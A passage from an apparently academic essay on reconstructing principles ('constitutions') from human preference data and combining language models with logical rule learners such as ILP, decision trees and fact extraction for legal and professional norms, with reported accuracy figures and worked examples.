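Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without having guided them. One of their principles is to prefer overly long answers. It applied to about 97 per cent of the pairs in two large datasets and matched people's choices in about 57 per cent of those. Few people can have wanted padding, so they may have been choosing thorough answers, which tend to be longer. By default, the program discards any principle that applies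 to less than a tenth of the data. This threshold is much more lenient than the majority rule for Chinese judgments, but it would still remove an exception for emergency warnings.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes asking people to write down why they preferred an answer, so that the language model has less to infer. Možina and colleagues attached an expert's reasons to decisions about benefits for a similar purpose. Reasons would help to show whether an answer was preferred because it was thorough or because it was long, although they also need interpreting.

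### Principles that do not add up to a rule

Agreeing on a list of principles does not settle what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* by separating three tasks: proposing the principles, deciding which answer each principle favours, and combining these judgements into a verdict. In the original method, a language model does all three, so nobody can see how it resolves a conflict between, say, honesty and politeness.

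They tested six language models on three datasets. When a language model read the whole constitution and chose an answer, it matched people's choices 64.5 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote among the constitution's principles matched 60.7 per cent of those choices. The two methods used the same principles but agreed in only 73.4 per cent of cases.

The votes were also unstable. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72 per cent of the time. A single model that applied the same principle twice gave the same vote about 80 per cent of the time. A professional body would find this hard to accept, because the same architect could be found guilty one day and innocent the next under an unchanged rule. The comparison also suggests that much of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency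 within each model.

Clifford and colleagues then improved how the program finds principles. The new version drops weak ones early and shows the language model cases where mediocre ones succeed and fail, so that it can rewrite them. This resembles ILP's use of negative examples more closely than SILVER does. Majority vote rose to 64.6 per cent, close to the language model's 65.5 per cent, and the two methods gave the same answer in 78.4 per cent of cases. The language model had probably been making up for vague principles with its own judgement, and did so less once they were clearer.

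These figures are modest, because guessing would match half of people's choices. Different language models also proposed different principles that reconstructed the choices about equally well. This is the old problem that many rules can fit the same cases, but two prose constitutions are harder to compare than two logical rules. Clifford and colleagues suggest using the disagreements to find cases that need a person's attention. That would help with the last of the four tests, whether a learner recognises unsettled cases. But models trained on similar texts may all make the same confident guess about an unsettled case, such as the electric toy car.

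### Adding a logical learner

In a hybrid system, a language model can read the cases while a separate program learns how the conditions combine. The two ways to do this differ in who chooses the conditions.

| Method | Who names the conditions? | Who decides whether they hold? | How do they combine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILP on hand-described cases | designer | person | learned logical rule |
| Prose principles alone | language model | language model | the language model's judgement |
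| Prose principles with a decision tree | language model | language model | learned logical rule |
| Fact extraction followed by ILP | designer | language model | learned logical rule |

Clifford and colleagues tried the version with a decision tree. A language model proposed the principles and recorded the vote from each one, and a standard program learned a tree from the votes and people's choices. A decision tree is simpler than the rules ILP can learn, but its steps are just as explicit. With the improved principles, the trees matched 62.3 per cent of people's choices, slightly fewer than majority vote did, although the margins of error overlap.

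They offer a mathematical reason why a tree might do worse. A tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority order, in which the first relevant principle decides, is one of Rivest's decision lists and needs only 2d + 1, or 59. Short logical rules therefore suit norms in which one consideration overrides another, and do badly when many weak considerations add up. Choices between chatbot answers may well depend on many weak considerations, whereas an exception for emergency warnings overrides other considerations. The trees' lower score is therefore little evidence of how they would do on a professional code.

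In the other version, a designer fixes the list of predicates and a language model fills them in. Vasileiadis and colleagues' test of ABALearn on short stories took roughly this approach. But a language model had written those stories from the features, so each story contained what the extractor had to find. A real judgment contains many other details, and may omit a feature because nobody disputed it.

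*Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (Nguyen, Toni and colleagues, 2023) sets out several ways to connect a program that extracts facts to one that applies rules. It is a position paper without experiments, and people write the rules in PROLEG, a logic programming system for Japanese law. But how to pass on the extracted facts also matters when a program learns the rules. In the paper's example, an invented law gives friends a certain right unless they have known each other for a long time. The case concerns Ken and Francesca, who have collaborated for a while and are on good terms.

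In the simplest design, the language model outputs plain facts, such as that the two are friends and that the exception applies, so they do not have the right. In another design, it outputs probabilities, such as 0.51 that they are friends and 0.73 that the exception applies. If friendship and the exception are independent, the probability that they have the right is 0.51 × 0.27, or about 14 per cent. Unlike the plain facts, the probabilities show that the case is doubtful.

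However, like XAI-LAW's treatment of the handbag, it does not separate missing information from vagueness. The 0.51 could mean either that the text contains too little information about Ken and Francesca or that "friends" has no sharp boundary.

Extraction also introduces errors that the logical learner cannot detect. If a language model gets each of ten features right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of its case descriptions will be entirely correct. Learners such as ILASP can tolerate random errors, which mostly act as noise, but consistent errors are more harmful. If the model always records a talk to a dozen neighbours as public, while the committee treats such talks as private, the ILP program will learn a spurious exception for small audiences. The same problem arises when a clerk and a committee mean different things by a "large" dog.
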